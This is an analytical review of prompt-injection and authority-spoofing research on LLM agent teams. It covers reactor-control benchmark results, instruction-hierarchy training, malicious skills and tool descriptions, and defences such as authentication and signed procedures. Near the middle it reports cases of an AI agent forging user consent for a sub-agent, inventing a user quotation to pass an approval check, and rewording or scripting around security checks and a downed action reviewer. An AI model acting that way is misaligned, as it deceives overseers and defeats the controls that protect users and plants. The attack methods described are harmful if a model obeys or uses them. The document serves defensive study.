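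In the main experiment, the attacker wrote fresh messages against each of two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues tested each model in eight settings, which combined two starting conditions with guardrails on or off and the advisor present or absent. They ran 72 sessions per setting and dropped a few with simulator errors, leaving 574 per model.

The second experiment replayed the attacker's messages from 149 recorded sessions word for word against those two models and two others, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 35B, so every model faced the same messages in the same order.

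| Model | Fresh attacks | Replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% (17 sessions) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% (13 sessions) |
| Gemma 4 26B | Not tested | 12.1% (18 sessions) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Not tested | 11.4% (17 sessions) |

Claude Haiku did much worse than GPT-5.4 mini against fresh attacks and slightly better against replayed ones. The gap in the fresh attacks is too large to be chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 20.4–27.3% for GPT and 33.7–41.4% for Claude. These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the sessions came in pairs that used the same strategy. In the replay, the two models differ by only four sessions out of 149, which could easily be chance. Claude's clear disadvantage disappeared in the replay, but this doesn't show that Claude is the safer model.

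One likely reason is that a fresh attacker can adapt to the replies of the model it is attacking. If Claude's replies revealed more openings, a fresh attacker could exploit them, whereas a recorded attack stays the same whatever the model replies. Lee and colleagues also warn that they generated some of the recordings against one "seed" model, which could bias the replay towards that model's weaknesses.

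Their selection of recordings may matter too. Among other conditions, they kept only sessions with at least three attacker turns. But a session stops at the first breach, and they report that almost all breaches came within the first three turns. The rule would have removed every attack that worked in one or two turns, and those are presumably some of the best.

The breach rates for fresh attacks, 23.7% and 37.5%, are a better guide to the risk from an adaptive adversary than the 8.7% to 12.1% reported in the benchmark's abstract. The abstract attributes those lower rates to adaptive attacks, but they come from replaying recorded attacks, which don't adapt.

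### Strategies and the compromised helper

Lee and colleagues sort the attacks into four strategies. In authority spoofing, the attacker poses as a manager, regulator or vendor. In gradual escalation, the attacker builds context and trust before making the harmful request. Urgency injection uses time pressure, and knowledge-driven attacks aim to extract hidden information such as the agents' standing instructions.

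| Strategy | GPT, fresh | Claude, fresh | GPT, replay | Claude, replay | Gemma, replay | Qwen, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority spoofing | 37.8% | 54.2% | 22.6% | 16.1% | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Gradual escalation | 29.2% | 50.3% | 4.9% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 12.2% |
| Urgency injection | 18.9% | 34.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Knowledge-driven | 9.0% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 3.4% | 10.3% | 6.9% |

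Against fresh attacks, both models were most vulnerable to false claims of authority and least vulnerable to knowledge-driven attacks, which try to extract information. That fits the idea that a team is at risk when it grants authority based on a message's own claims. The low success rate of knowledge-driven attacks is harder to interpret, because an attack that obtained the agents' instructions without disturbing the plant would still count as a failure.

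This ranking doesn't hold in the replay. Urgency worked best against Gemma and Qwen, and authority spoofing worked worst against Qwen. But these percentages come from very few breaches. Qwen's 6.5% for authority spoofing is two sessions out of 31, and GPT's 22.6% is seven.

A strategy also doesn't identify the channel, since an attacker can claim authority as a regulator through channel A, as a plant manager through channel B or as a vendor through channel C. Lee and colleagues come closest to a single-channel result with one of the nine narrower goals they gave the attacker, which was to use the compromised auxiliary agent (channel D) to induce an action of class L3 or above. With fresh attacks, 28.1% of these sessions ended in a breach for GPT and 47.5% for Claude.

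For comparison, attackers who impersonated the plant manager to get the same class of action breached GPT's team in 24.2% of sessions and Claude's in 50.0%. On these figures, a compromised helper was about as dangerous as a forged manager. The replay included only 17 sessions with the auxiliary-agent goal, in which attackers breached GPT's and Qwen's teams four times each, Claude's twice and Gemma's once.

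Attempts to game the simulated supervisor's approval succeeded in 37.5% of fresh sessions against GPT and 49.2% against Claude. The reliability of an approval step is limited by the information and rules it is based on, and a real supervisor might be easier or harder to fool than the simulated one.

Lee and colleagues say the defences reliably stop attacks that mask alarms on the pressuriser, the vessel that controls coolant pressure. They credit the lock on protected alarms for the low fresh rates, which were 7.8% for GPT and 14.1% for Claude. In the replay, however, attacks with the same goal breached Gemma's team in seven of 18 sessions and Qwen's in four, so the protection must have depended partly on the model.

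### When guardrails and an advisor help

Turning on all the guardrails lowered GPT's overall breach rate from 27.1% to 20.2% and raised Claude's from 36.4% to 38.5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify a guardrail separately from the model it protects. The eight settings behind those averages give a messier picture:

| Start | Guardrails | GPT, no advisor | GPT, advisor | Claude, no advisor | Claude, advisor |
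|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Off | 26.4% | 18.1% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Steady | On | 20.8% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Leak | Off | 23.6% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 33.3% |
| Leak | On | 29.2% | 29.2% | 44.4% | 33.3% |

With a steady plant and all guardrails on (second row), adding the advisor cut GPT's breach rate from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised Claude's from 33.3% to 43.1%. Lee and colleagues found in the logs that the Claude-based advisor approved many requests from false authorities that the GPT-based advisor rejected. A reviewer built on the same model as the operators is likely to share their weaknesses, and its approval can make a bad request look safer.

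But the evidence for a change is stronger for GPT than for Claude. GPT's breaches fell from 15 sessions to one, which is very unlikely to be chance, at least within this single set of runs. The rise in Claude's breaches, from 24 to 31 out of 72, could easily be chance.

The third row shows the opposite pattern. With a leak and no guardrails, GPT had more breaches with the advisor than without it (40.3% against 23.6%), and Claude had fewer (33.3% against 40.8%). Averaged over all four rows, the advisor lowered both models' rates by about three percentage points. The second row is therefore not enough to conclude that advisors help GPT and hurt Claude. Their effect also seems to depend on the state of the plant and the other defences, unless much of the variation is noise.

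The guardrails' effect also changes direction within each model, although Lee and colleagues write that the direction depends on the model and not on the configuration. In their figures, guardrails raised GPT's rate from 23.6% to 29.2% with a leak and no advisor, and lowered Claude's from 38.2% to 33.3% with a steady plant and no advisor. They report an 11.1-point drop for GPT with a leak and no advisor, but that drop occurred with a leak and an advisor. It is safer to conclude that guardrails probably helped GPT somewhat and had no clear effect on Claude.

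They suggest the difference arises because guardrails react only to structured output, such as an action request or a citation, and Claude expressed more of its harmful turns as ordinary prose. This is plausible for checks on messages between agents, but it doesn't fully explain the breaches, because changing the plant requires an action and the fixed table classifies every action.

The attacker started without a valid signature, so a signature check that rejected every unsigned message should have stopped nearly all the attacks. Yet with all guardrails on, 20.2% of sessions against GPT and 38.5% against Claude still ended in a breach. Either the attacker's forgeries passed or the check let unverified messages through in some form, since each guardrail can allow, modify or block a message. Lee and colleagues don't report how often each happened, though those figures would be very useful to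 anyone deciding how much to rely on authentication.

### Do the models fail on different attacks?

Of the 149 replayed sessions, 50 breached at least one model's team and none breached all four. Lee and colleagues call the models' weaknesses "nearly disjoint" and treat this as their main finding. If that were true, combining different models would be a powerful defence.

But low breach rates produce little overlap even when the failures have nothing to do with each other. Let $p_i$ be the share of sessions that breached model $i$. If the four models failed independently, the expected number of sessions that breached at least one would be

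$$149\left(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{4}(1-p_i)\right) \approx 149 \times (1 - 0.630) \approx 55,$$

and the expected number that breached all four would be

$$149 \prod_{i=1}^{4} p_i \approx 0.02.$$

So a count of zero for all four is what anyone should expect. The published numbers of unique and shared failures are enough to work out the rest of the distribution:

| Teams breached by the same session | Observed sessions | Expected if failures were independent |
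|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 93.8 |
| One | 37 | 46.0 |
| Two | 11 | 8.4 |
| Three | 2 | 0.7 |
| Four | 0 | 0.02 |

The 65 breaches fell in 50 different sessions. They would have fallen in 65 if no two models had failed in the same session, and in just 18 if the failures had been nested, with the weakest model failing wherever any other did. Independent failures would be expected to fall in 55, so the failures overlapped slightly more than chance predicts. The difference is about two standard deviations, which is weak evidence that some sessions were hard for every model. Lee and colleagues are right that the failures are not nested, but there is no sign that one model is especially likely to hold up where another fails.

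Each model also faced each recorded session only once, so the apparent differences between models could be mostly luck. If every session had the same 11% chance of breaching any team, four runs of GPT alone would produce a table much like the one above, with four sets of failures that barely overlapped. Replaying the same 149 sessions against the same model several times would test this. If the same 17 sessions breached GPT's team each time, rather than a different 17, they would reveal a real weakness of GPT.

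The overall rates have the same problem. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 5–14% for Claude, the best performer in the replay, and 8–18% for Gemma, the worst. The profiles of individual weaknesses are even less certain. The figures for Claude's worst goals in the replay are based on three breaches in 14 sessions. Gemma's seven breaches in 18 sessions on pressuriser alarms might reflect a real weakness, but this is also the largest of 36 such figures, and the largest of many noisy figures tends to be high even by chance.

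Lee and colleagues also consider a panel of all four models that permits an action only if every member agrees. Since no session breached all four, they calculate that the panel would have had a breach rate of 0% on these recordings. They call this an upper bound on what a panel could achieve, because an adaptive attacker could look for messages that work on all the members, and a real panel would be slower, costlier and prone to disagreement.

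The calculation also assumes that the panel could have stopped whatever went wrong in each breached session, but the four models never voted on the same action. Each ran its own plant, and conditions in the plants diverged as soon as the teams made different choices. A veto also can't prevent harm from inaction. In 94 of the 149 sessions, the plant had a coolant leak and the team needed to act, so the plant could have lost a safety function if the panel kept blocking its members' proposals. Even if the panel would have had no breaches in 149 sessions, that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, which is high for a reactor.

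### Gaps in the evidence

Lee and colleagues treat unprompted mistakes as separate from attacks, but they don't report how often the teams lost a safety function with no attacker. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much harm the attacks added. This matters most in the leak sessions, where the plant is already deteriorating. GPT's average breach rate was 16.7% with a steady plant and 30.6% with a leak. The alarms may have made the team easier to manipulate, or the team may have handled some of the leaks badly even without an attack.

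Agents make many mistakes in this kind of work even without an attack. *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* describes agents carrying out a reactor shutdown and restart, a procedure with 26 steps and 66 control actions. Across 100 trials of each design, a single agent achieved 66.12% completion, and a team with a leader, a planner and an executor achieved 78.46%. An incomplete procedure is much less serious than a lost safety function, but error rates like these make a no-attack comparison essential.

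All four models in NRT-Bench are small, although Lee and colleagues call them frontier models. Larger models might resist more of the attacks, or a stronger attacker might find more attacks that work. Each model ran with a single random seed. The simulator is simplified and built from public documents, so the results are about how agents handle messages under pressure and can't be used to predict how a real reactor would behave.

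The data splits are also labelled inconsistently. The main text calls the 149 replayed sessions the test split, while an appendix calls them the training split and lists a separate test split of 43. Anyone who tuned a defence on the "training" data and then compared it with the published results would be testing it on the same sessions used to tune it.

The biggest gap for understanding channels is that the main results contain no breach rates by channel. Lee and colleagues say that they release the attack data, but in the appendix they say that they *will* open it, and in July 2026 Hugging Face's page for *NRT-Bench* linked no dataset. No public copy has turned up since, so outsiders can't yet calculate the rates. Even with a release, researchers might have to infer the channel from the text or the attacker's goal, because the appendix mentions the attacker's messages, the test settings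 and the baseline model's outcome, but no channel label. The 149 replayed sessions would also average only about 37 per channel, with around four breaches per channel for any one model, which is too few to rank the channels.

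## Messages that claim to come from people in charge

In NRT-Bench, fresh attacks worked best when the attacker falsely claimed authority. Such claims suit the channels where a team expects requests: chat, email, work tickets, regulatory notices and instructions from supervisors. A team that ignored all these requests would be useless, so it has to decide which to act on.

Some of these channels mix content from different writers. In a work ticket, the requester types a description, and the ticket software separately records whether a manager has approved the job. If the agent receives the whole ticket as text, a requester can falsely write in the description that a manager has approved the job, and the model receives that claim in the same form as the real approval record. The team's software can avoid this by reading the approval status from its own field.

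A regulator has authority over the company, but probably not over a particular pump. Even a genuine regulatory notice should therefore go to the plant's managers, who decide what the team should do about it.

### Four kinds of sender

| Sender | What authentication can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who claims no rank | At most, that the same sender has written before | Whether the message is true |
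| Outsider posing as an insider | That the sender can't pass an insider's check | Whether the message is false, since an impostor can also report real facts |
| Thief with an insider's account | That the sender has the insider's password or key | Who is using it |
| Insider with bad intent | Who sent the order | Why they sent it, or whether it is a good order |

Authentication helps most against impostors, provided the agents treat an unauthenticated sender as a reason not to obey. The software that checks the sender must also report the result to the agents itself, because anyone can write in a message that it is verified. If an employee forwards a forged order from their own account, the check correctly identifies the employee but does not verify who wrote the order.

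A login system can't distinguish a thief using a manager's account from a malicious manager, and the two call for different second checks. A phone call to the manager exposes a thief, but a malicious manager will confirm the order. Stopping a malicious manager requires a second employee to review the evidence independently, or a limit on what any one manager can order. Authentication still leaves a record of who gave the order, which may deter some insiders and helps an investigation afterwards.

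### Why false authority, urgency and escalation work

A team that receives an urgent order can obey at once or check first. Let $p$ be the probability that the order is genuine, $D$ the loss from delaying a genuine order, and $H$ the harm from obeying a false one. If a check would settle the question but take time, obeying at once makes sense only if

$$pD > (1-p)H.$$

The adversary writes the message, so they can influence the team's estimates of all three quantities. Claiming to be the plant manager raises the estimate of $p$, and claiming that the plant has two minutes left raises the estimate of $D$. Urgency doesn't prove that a message is forged, because real emergencies are urgent too. However, the team can estimate $D$ from its instruments and procedures instead of the message.

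Gradual escalation makes $H$ look small. Suppose an adversary asks the team to slow the cooling pump by 5% of its current speed, and repeats the request ten times, instead of asking the team to stop the pump. Each step looks minor, but the pump ends up at about 60% of its original speed. A limit on the total change would catch this, but reviewing each request on its own might not. The agent's earlier agreements also stay in its prompt, where they can make the next request look like a continuation of approved work.

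Training a model to ignore all three kinds of pressure would be a mistake, because supervisors do have authority, some orders can't wait, and much legitimate work proceeds in small steps. The model has to respond to these features when they are real, but an adversary can imitate them in text.

### Imitating a role

An adversary can forge role markers, but can also claim a role in ordinary words. Software can strip forged markers from outside content, but it can't remove every sentence that claims to come from a supervisor without also removing legitimate messages.

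Ye and colleagues tested how much such claims matter. They took a command to send a private file to an outside server and worded the text around it in 212 different ways. Some of these frames stated that the command came from the user, and others imitated the chat format of a different model. The researchers put each framed command in a web page that an agent had to summarise, and measured how strongly the model internally represented the command as the user's. Frames that named the user as the source made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% of scores. Even among the frames that named the user, those with higher scores tended to steal the file more often.

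A human supervisor's rank is even harder for a model to identify, because the usual message roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool) don't include one for supervisors. An order that a supervisor sends by email enters the prompt as tool output, so the model has to infer the sender's rank from the text unless the team's software supplies it.

Deployers can state in the system prompt whose orders the model should follow, but the model may not give every line the same weight. Ye and colleagues found that text registered less strongly as system text the later it appeared, and that adding more system markers made no difference. A rule about checking senders may therefore work less well near the end of a long set of instructions. They tested only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may track roles better.

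### Training a model to rank instructions

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, developed a way to train the instruction hierarchy more robustly. The OpenAI researchers rank instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool. Let $R_0$ be the set of all possible responses and $S_i$ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank $i$, counting from the top. The acceptable responses after rank $i$ are

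$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap S_i,$$

unless the two sets have no response in common, in which case $R_i = R_{i-1}$.

A lower-ranked instruction can therefore narrow the choice that higher ranks leave open. If it would leave no acceptable response, the model ignores it.

This rule only resolves conflicts between instructions. If no higher-ranked instruction forbids stopping the cooling pump, an order to stop it creates no conflict, and a model that follows the rule literally has to obey, even if the order came from a tool. A deployer who wants to prevent this has to state the limit in a higher-ranked instruction.

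OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (10 March 2026) lists three pitfalls in training this behaviour by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. The model may fail because the task is too hard rather than because it ranked the instructions wrongly. Another model acting as judge may reward the wrong response. The trained model may also learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

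To avoid the first two, Guo and colleagues used simple tasks that a short Python program can grade. A system message might require every answer to contain a certain word, or forbid the model to reveal a PIN. Each task has a blank space for a lower-ranked message, which an attacker model fills in during training. The attacker, which has no safety training, proposes a message, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of tries. The researchers then sample several responses to the final message, grade them and update the model. The attacker never changes, but its attacks get harder because it revises them against a model that is improving.

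To discourage refusals, they added harmless requests that the attacker had reworded to look forbidden, and counted refusing one as a failure. For example, the system prompt might protect a secret PIN while the user asks for a made-up PIN to test some software.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Average robustness, the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. The gain was smaller on unfamiliar tasks. On the 12 instruction-conflict benchmarks they present as tests of generalisation, the published scores average 88.9% before training and 94.8% after.

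The model also got better at resisting a kind of impersonation absent from its training, in which the user's turn contains a fake system message that gives the attacker authority. People who could keep revising their attacks still sometimes succeeded. Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers to attack the models, with bounties for success. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of their assigned tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, up from 33). Adding a second copy of the model to check its responses lowered the success rate to 7.1%.

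Training did not make the model refuse harmless requests much more often. On harmless requests built like the training tasks, the share it handled correctly rose from 79% to 100%, as expected after practice on similar ones. On a separate set derived from the game Tensor Trust, the share fell from 91% to 90%. But the model's win rate against OpenAI's older model o1 on typical chat questions fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI lists these figures under the heading "No capability regressions", while the paper more accurately calls them slight regressions.

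When Guo and colleagues left out the harmless lookalikes, average robustness rose slightly, to 95.7%, but the average on the two refusal tests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. Helpfulness on safety-related requests also fell, from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Ye and colleagues argue that training against known attack patterns makes models worse at following real instructions. In their view, a model that can't tell who wrote a command has to be suspicious of every command of that type, including a legitimate user's, so the model decides what to allow instead of the people in charge. The results without the lookalikes fit this argument. But with the lookalikes, the model avoided most of the extra refusals and lost only 1.6 points of robustness, so the trade-off can be much milder than the argument suggests.

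This kind of training helps against an outsider who types a fake system message into a chat. It helps much less with orders sent by email, because a manager's real email and a forged one both arrive as tool output, at the lowest rank. It also can't detect a stolen account. If the team's software places the manager's chat messages in the user's turn, the thief's messages get the same rank, and a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will obey them.

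The score for conflicts between two privileged sources, system and developer instructions, stayed at 0.86, while the scores for conflicts between either of these and the user rose to 0.95. Guo and colleagues don't explain the difference. Faulty grading could account for part of it, since this benchmark may use a model as judge. Guo and colleagues publish two examples of a judge wrongly declaring that the attacker had won, and in both, a developer message contradicted the system message.

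### Claims of permission that nobody can verify

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports a test of how models respond to claims of permission. An investigator model ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with each model, and a judge model scored the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour. One was accepting unverifiable authorisation, in which a model treats a claim of authority or permission it cannot check as verified, then does something it would otherwise decline. Mythos 5.1 did this more readily than Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, and about as readily as its predecessor, Mythos 5.

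The scores combine how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is, averaged over scenarios on many unrelated subjects, so they don't give the share of false claims that a model accepts. The judge was Mythos 5, which scored worse than Opus 5 on this behaviour and may have missed cases where a model accepted a claim too easily. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced successors in November, so the comparison describes models that are now one version old.

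Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, so a deployer should probably give it a clear rule rather than leave it to judge whether a claim of permission sounds convincing. For example, the rule could be that nobody may stop the pump without confirmation from the control desk.

Anthropic's test gives only limited evidence about gradual escalation. The company acknowledges that it may take many turns to talk a model into something harmful, and that its audit has little coverage of very long sessions. A related result comes from sessions where the investigator inserted harmful replies into the conversation as if the model had already given them. Mythos 5.1 was then slightly more likely than Opus 5 to behave badly, but less likely than Mythos 5. In gradual escalation, the agent produces such replies itself.

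False claims of permission can also come from inside the team. While monitoring its own use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that a sub-agent had refused to post a code review because another agent's message did not count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then tried to start a new sub-agent with an instruction written as if the user had typed it. In it, Fable 5.1 wrote that the review was the user's own, when the user had only asked for it to be posted. A separate safeguard blocked the command. In another case, Fable 5.1 satisfied a check that required the user's explicit approval for a deletion by supplying a quotation the user had never written.

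Anthropic found this kind of workaround in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and the model was trying to finish its assigned work, not pursue a goal of its own. But these cases show a flaw in any approval step that accepts text from the agent that needs the approval. By the least-trusted-writer argument, such an approval should carry no more authority than the agent itself. The approval should come through a button or login that the agent can't operate.

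### When the authentication system is down

Requiring the team to obey only authenticated messages would solve most of these problems by stopping ordinary impostors, though not people with stolen credentials or malicious insiders. But it would also block legitimate orders when authentication fails. For example, a fire in a server room might disable a plant's login system and slow its cooling pump. If the shift supervisor then used an open chat channel to tell the team to start the backup pump, the team would ignore a correct and urgent order because the login system was down.

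An exception for outages would be worse. An adversary could gain control by disabling the login system and sending orders while it was down. If the team accepted unverified claims that the system had failed, the adversary wouldn't need to disable it.

The anonymous smoke warning suggests a better rule: a message can prompt an action but can't authorise one. Let $x$ be everything the team has confirmed for itself, including the plant's readings and its standing procedures. For an unauthenticated message $m$ and an action $a$, the team should apply

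$$\text{permitted}(a \mid m, x) = \text{permitted}(a \mid x).$$

The message may change which actions the team considers and what it checks first, but not which actions it may take.

When the supervisor asks the team to start the backup pump, the team checks the coolant temperature, sees that it is rising, and starts the pump, as the procedure requires. It would do the same if an adversary had sent the message, and no harm would follow. If the message instead asks the team to stop the main pump, and neither the readings nor the procedure supports that, the team keeps the pump running and tries to reach someone whose identity it can verify.

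The deployer has to decide in advance which actions count as protective, and this depends on the state of the plant. Starting a backup pump is usually harmless, but shutting down the whole plant is expensive and may create new risks. An adversary can also choose when to draw the team's attention to something, or flood the team with false warnings. Limiting how often unverified messages can trigger the same check would reduce this problem, but could delay a real warning. The rule also depends on the readings, which may be least reliable in the kind of emergency that disables a login system.

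Software outside the model should enforce the rule, because an agent may treat a broken check as an obstacle to its work. Anthropic found that when a faulty security check was blocking all of Fable 5.1's version-control commands, the model reworded one so that the check would not recognise it. When the program that reviews the model's actions went down, a near-final version of the model wrote a script to get around future outages. An agent that reasons this way about a failed login system might accept orders it had no authority to accept.

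The rule will sometimes block a genuine order. If a worker's arm is caught in the main pump, the supervisor is right to demand that it stop, but the temperature and pressure readings won't show why. The plant needs another way to stop the pump that doesn't depend on the login system or the agents, such as an emergency button beside the pump. Anyone who can press that button has already passed a physical check by getting into the pump hall. For orders that don't require anyone to be present, the plant could keep a second authentication method on separate equipment, such as one-time codes on paper.

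## Procedure documents, retrieved files and tool descriptions

The rule for unauthenticated messages relies on the plant's standing procedures, which the team treats as settled. But those procedures are documents that somebody wrote, delivered and stored. An adversary who can change one doesn't need to impersonate a manager, because the team's job is to follow procedures.

### Documents that inform and documents that direct

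A web page, an accident report or a supplier's data sheet gives the team facts to weigh. It may deserve to count as evidence, but it needs no authority over what the team does. Operating procedures, runbooks (step-by-step guides to handling known faults in computer systems), configuration files, skill files and tool descriptions direct the team, which opens them to find out what to do next. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that run networks and computer systems. It notes that much of the context for a repair is in work orders, manuals and handover notes, and that an unclear manual can lead an agent to make a change that disrupts a service.

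The same text can serve as information or as instructions, depending on the team's task. A team writing a market report would use a blog post about server repair only as a source of information, while a team repairing the server would follow its steps.

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that prepares an agent for a particular kind of work. The agent's system prompt lists each installed skill's name and a short description, and the agent opens the full instructions when a task seems to need them. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools, the server that offers a tool also supplies its description. The agent's software typically loads that description into the system prompt, as *MCP-ITP* (2026) explains. The instruction hierarchy ranks the system prompt highest, so a stranger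 who publishes a tool can get text into the place meant for the people who set up the agent.

A rule against following any instructions found in data would make documents written to direct an agent useless. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, point out that a skill file consists entirely of instructions, so a defence has to find the bad ones. In one of their examples, a skill for making presentations tells the agent to upload a backup copy to a server after every change. The upload is good practice if the company owns the server and theft if an adversary does, but the file doesn't show who owns it.

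They tested 41 such ambiguous instructions in the skill files of coding agents. With no policy to guide them, the agents carried out between 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the test cases. The researchers then added a line to the system prompt that either allowed or forbade the action. For three of the models, they published these averages:

| Policy in the system prompt | Share of cases in which the agent carried out the instruction | Correct share |
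|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | Unclear |
| Action forbidden | 26.1% | 0% |
| Action allowed | 43.1% | 100% |

The prohibition helped, but explicit permission made the agents slightly less likely to act than having no policy. They may have been reacting to any mention of security without working out whether the action was permitted.

Instructions that were harmful under any policy, such as deleting the whole file system, succeeded in 8.5% of runs against Haiku 4.5 and 68.3% against GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Moving an instruction to a different line of the file affected the result more than changing the user's task did.

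### AgentPI

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a survey together with AgentPI, a benchmark of context-dependent tasks, in which the agent's action $a_t$ depends on the observation $o_{t-1}$ that a tool has just returned. In the five older benchmarks they reviewed, the user's request alone determined the plan, so a defence could discard everything the agent read with little loss.

AgentPI has five types of context-dependent task, each with a matching attack. The last column applies the distinction between authority and evidential weight.

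| Task type | Example request | Attack | Effect of the planted text | Property exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | Check that a refund arrived, then move it to savings | Action switching | The agent pays a bill instead | Authority |
| Filling in a value | Send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner | Parameter manipulation | A false total changes the amount | Evidential weight |
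| Conditional decision | Transfer money only if the balance exceeds $5,000 | Branch divergence | A note contradicts the recorded balance of $100 | Evidential weight |
| Calculation | Send a rebate to the client who made the largest payment | Reasoning corruption | A note calls the data corrupt and names another client | Evidential weight |
| Delegated authority | Read a termination code from a payment record and use it to cancel | Delegation exploitation | A fake error message proposes a transfer instead | Authority |

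The benchmark contains ten samples of each type in each of four simulated settings (banking, travel booking, office work and Slack), for a total of 200 samples and 66 tools. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on it, all with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They report token use relative to an undefended agent, which used about 4,500 input tokens and 470 output tokens.

| Defence | Method | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
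|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after the tool output | 105% | 107% | 102% |
| Delimiters | Marks where outside data begins and ends | 94% | 97% | 94% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords text to break up a planted command | 97% | 101% | 108% |
| Instruction defence | Warns the model about planted commands | 95% | 103% | 97% |
| Tool filter | Removes tools that the request doesn't seem to need | 84% | 77% | 92% |
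| Task Shield | Checks each action against the user's task with another model | 311% | 178% | 274% |
| Melon | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 192% | 213% | 155% |
| Progent | Applies written rules about which tool calls to allow | 79% | 104% | 111% |

The defenses Melon and Progent cut the success of action switching and delegation exploitation to nearly zero. Both attacks need a tool call that the user didn't ask for, which a check on tool calls can block. The three attacks on evidential weight still worked. For example, if a false total makes the agent send a colleague too much money, a check on the action doesn't block the transfer, because it is still the type of action the user requested.

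The defences' effect on those three attacks is less clear. Wang and colleagues write that even strong defences brought no significant improvement. But their summary seems to report success rates for branch divergence and reasoning corruption of below 50% with defences and above 70% without, which would be a substantial drop.

Progent had low attack rates, but it completed fewer than 30% of the tasks even with no attack present. It ran faster than the undefended agent only because it often refused early and stopped. Refusing to use bank records also protects an agent from false ones. Defences that only change the prompt, such as delimiters and paraphrasing, kept the agent about as useful as before but hardly improved security. Wang and colleagues count 34 of the 41 published defences they reviewed as unable to support context-dependent tasks.

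AgentPI measures usefulness only in runs without an attack, so it doesn't show how often a defended agent finishes the right job while under attack. Its delegation example is also easier than what a plant's team would face, because the user authorises only a cancellation and a transfer is obviously a different action. If a user tells a plant's team to carry out a 40-step procedure and an adversary adds a 41st step, that step is part of the document the user told the team to follow.

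### From author to agent

A directing document passes through several hands before the agent reads it, and each step has its own writers.

| Step | Who can write | What an adversary could do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The authors, and anyone whose material they copy | Write a harmful step into a new document |
| Vendor delivery | The vendor's staff and suppliers, and whoever runs the download site | Alter an update to a trusted document |
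| Approval | The reviewers, and whoever runs the review software | Get a harmful document approved |
| Storage | Administrators, contractors and programs that synchronise files | Add or replace a file |
| Retrieval | Anyone who can add a competing document or influence the search | Make the wrong document come up first |
| Reading | The software that builds the prompt, and sometimes the website the agent is visiting | Change the text or the list of tools during the task |

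Let $W_i$ be the set of people and programs that can write at step $i$. The least-trusted-writer argument then applies to all of them together:

$$W = W_1 \cup W_2 \cup \dots \cup W_6.$$

If the reviewers sign the document at approval and the software verifies the signature just before the agent reads it, only $W_1 \cup W_2 \cup W_3$ can change its text. The signature doesn't determine which signed document the team retrieves.

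Anyone can publish a skill on most public marketplaces. In February 2026, a campaign called ClawHavoc used fake productivity skills to spread password-stealing software through ClawHub, a skill registry. *SkillGate* (2026) puts the number of malicious packages at 1,184, while *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's count of over 800. Both papers put their figure at roughly 20% of the registry, which implies totals of about 5,900 and 4,000 skills. The two counts therefore probably cover different dates or use different definitions.

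Searches of other marketplaces have found fewer malicious skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes one study that confirmed 157 malicious skills by running them, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 that hid a harmful payload inside something that looked useful. Honest authors can also create risks. In another study that *Beyond Maliciousness* cites, most of 473 popular skills had at least one configuration in which they would carry out a malicious action.

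Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, compared adding a new tool with a harmful description to making the description of an existing tool harmful. The agents received ordinary requests, such as to summarise a document, and an attack counted as successful only if it left evidence on the test machine, such as a new file. Averaged over eight models from 2024 and 2025, attacks succeeded in 82.8% of runs with new tools and 95.2% with altered descriptions. Every model also completed the users' requests more than 90% of the time, so the users would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

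The researchers suggest that agents trust familiar tools more. But they reset the test environment before each case, so it's unclear how an agent would know which tools were familiar. The payloads also used different disguises (a requirement of the new tool, a maintenance routine of the old one), which could explain the gap. A content filter lowered the success rate against GPT-4o from 99.7% to 84.4%. With the filter, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98.0% to 99.8%, a difference of only about three runs in 160. Some agents noticed the damage afterwards and reversed it, which can restore a deleted file but can't undo a leak.

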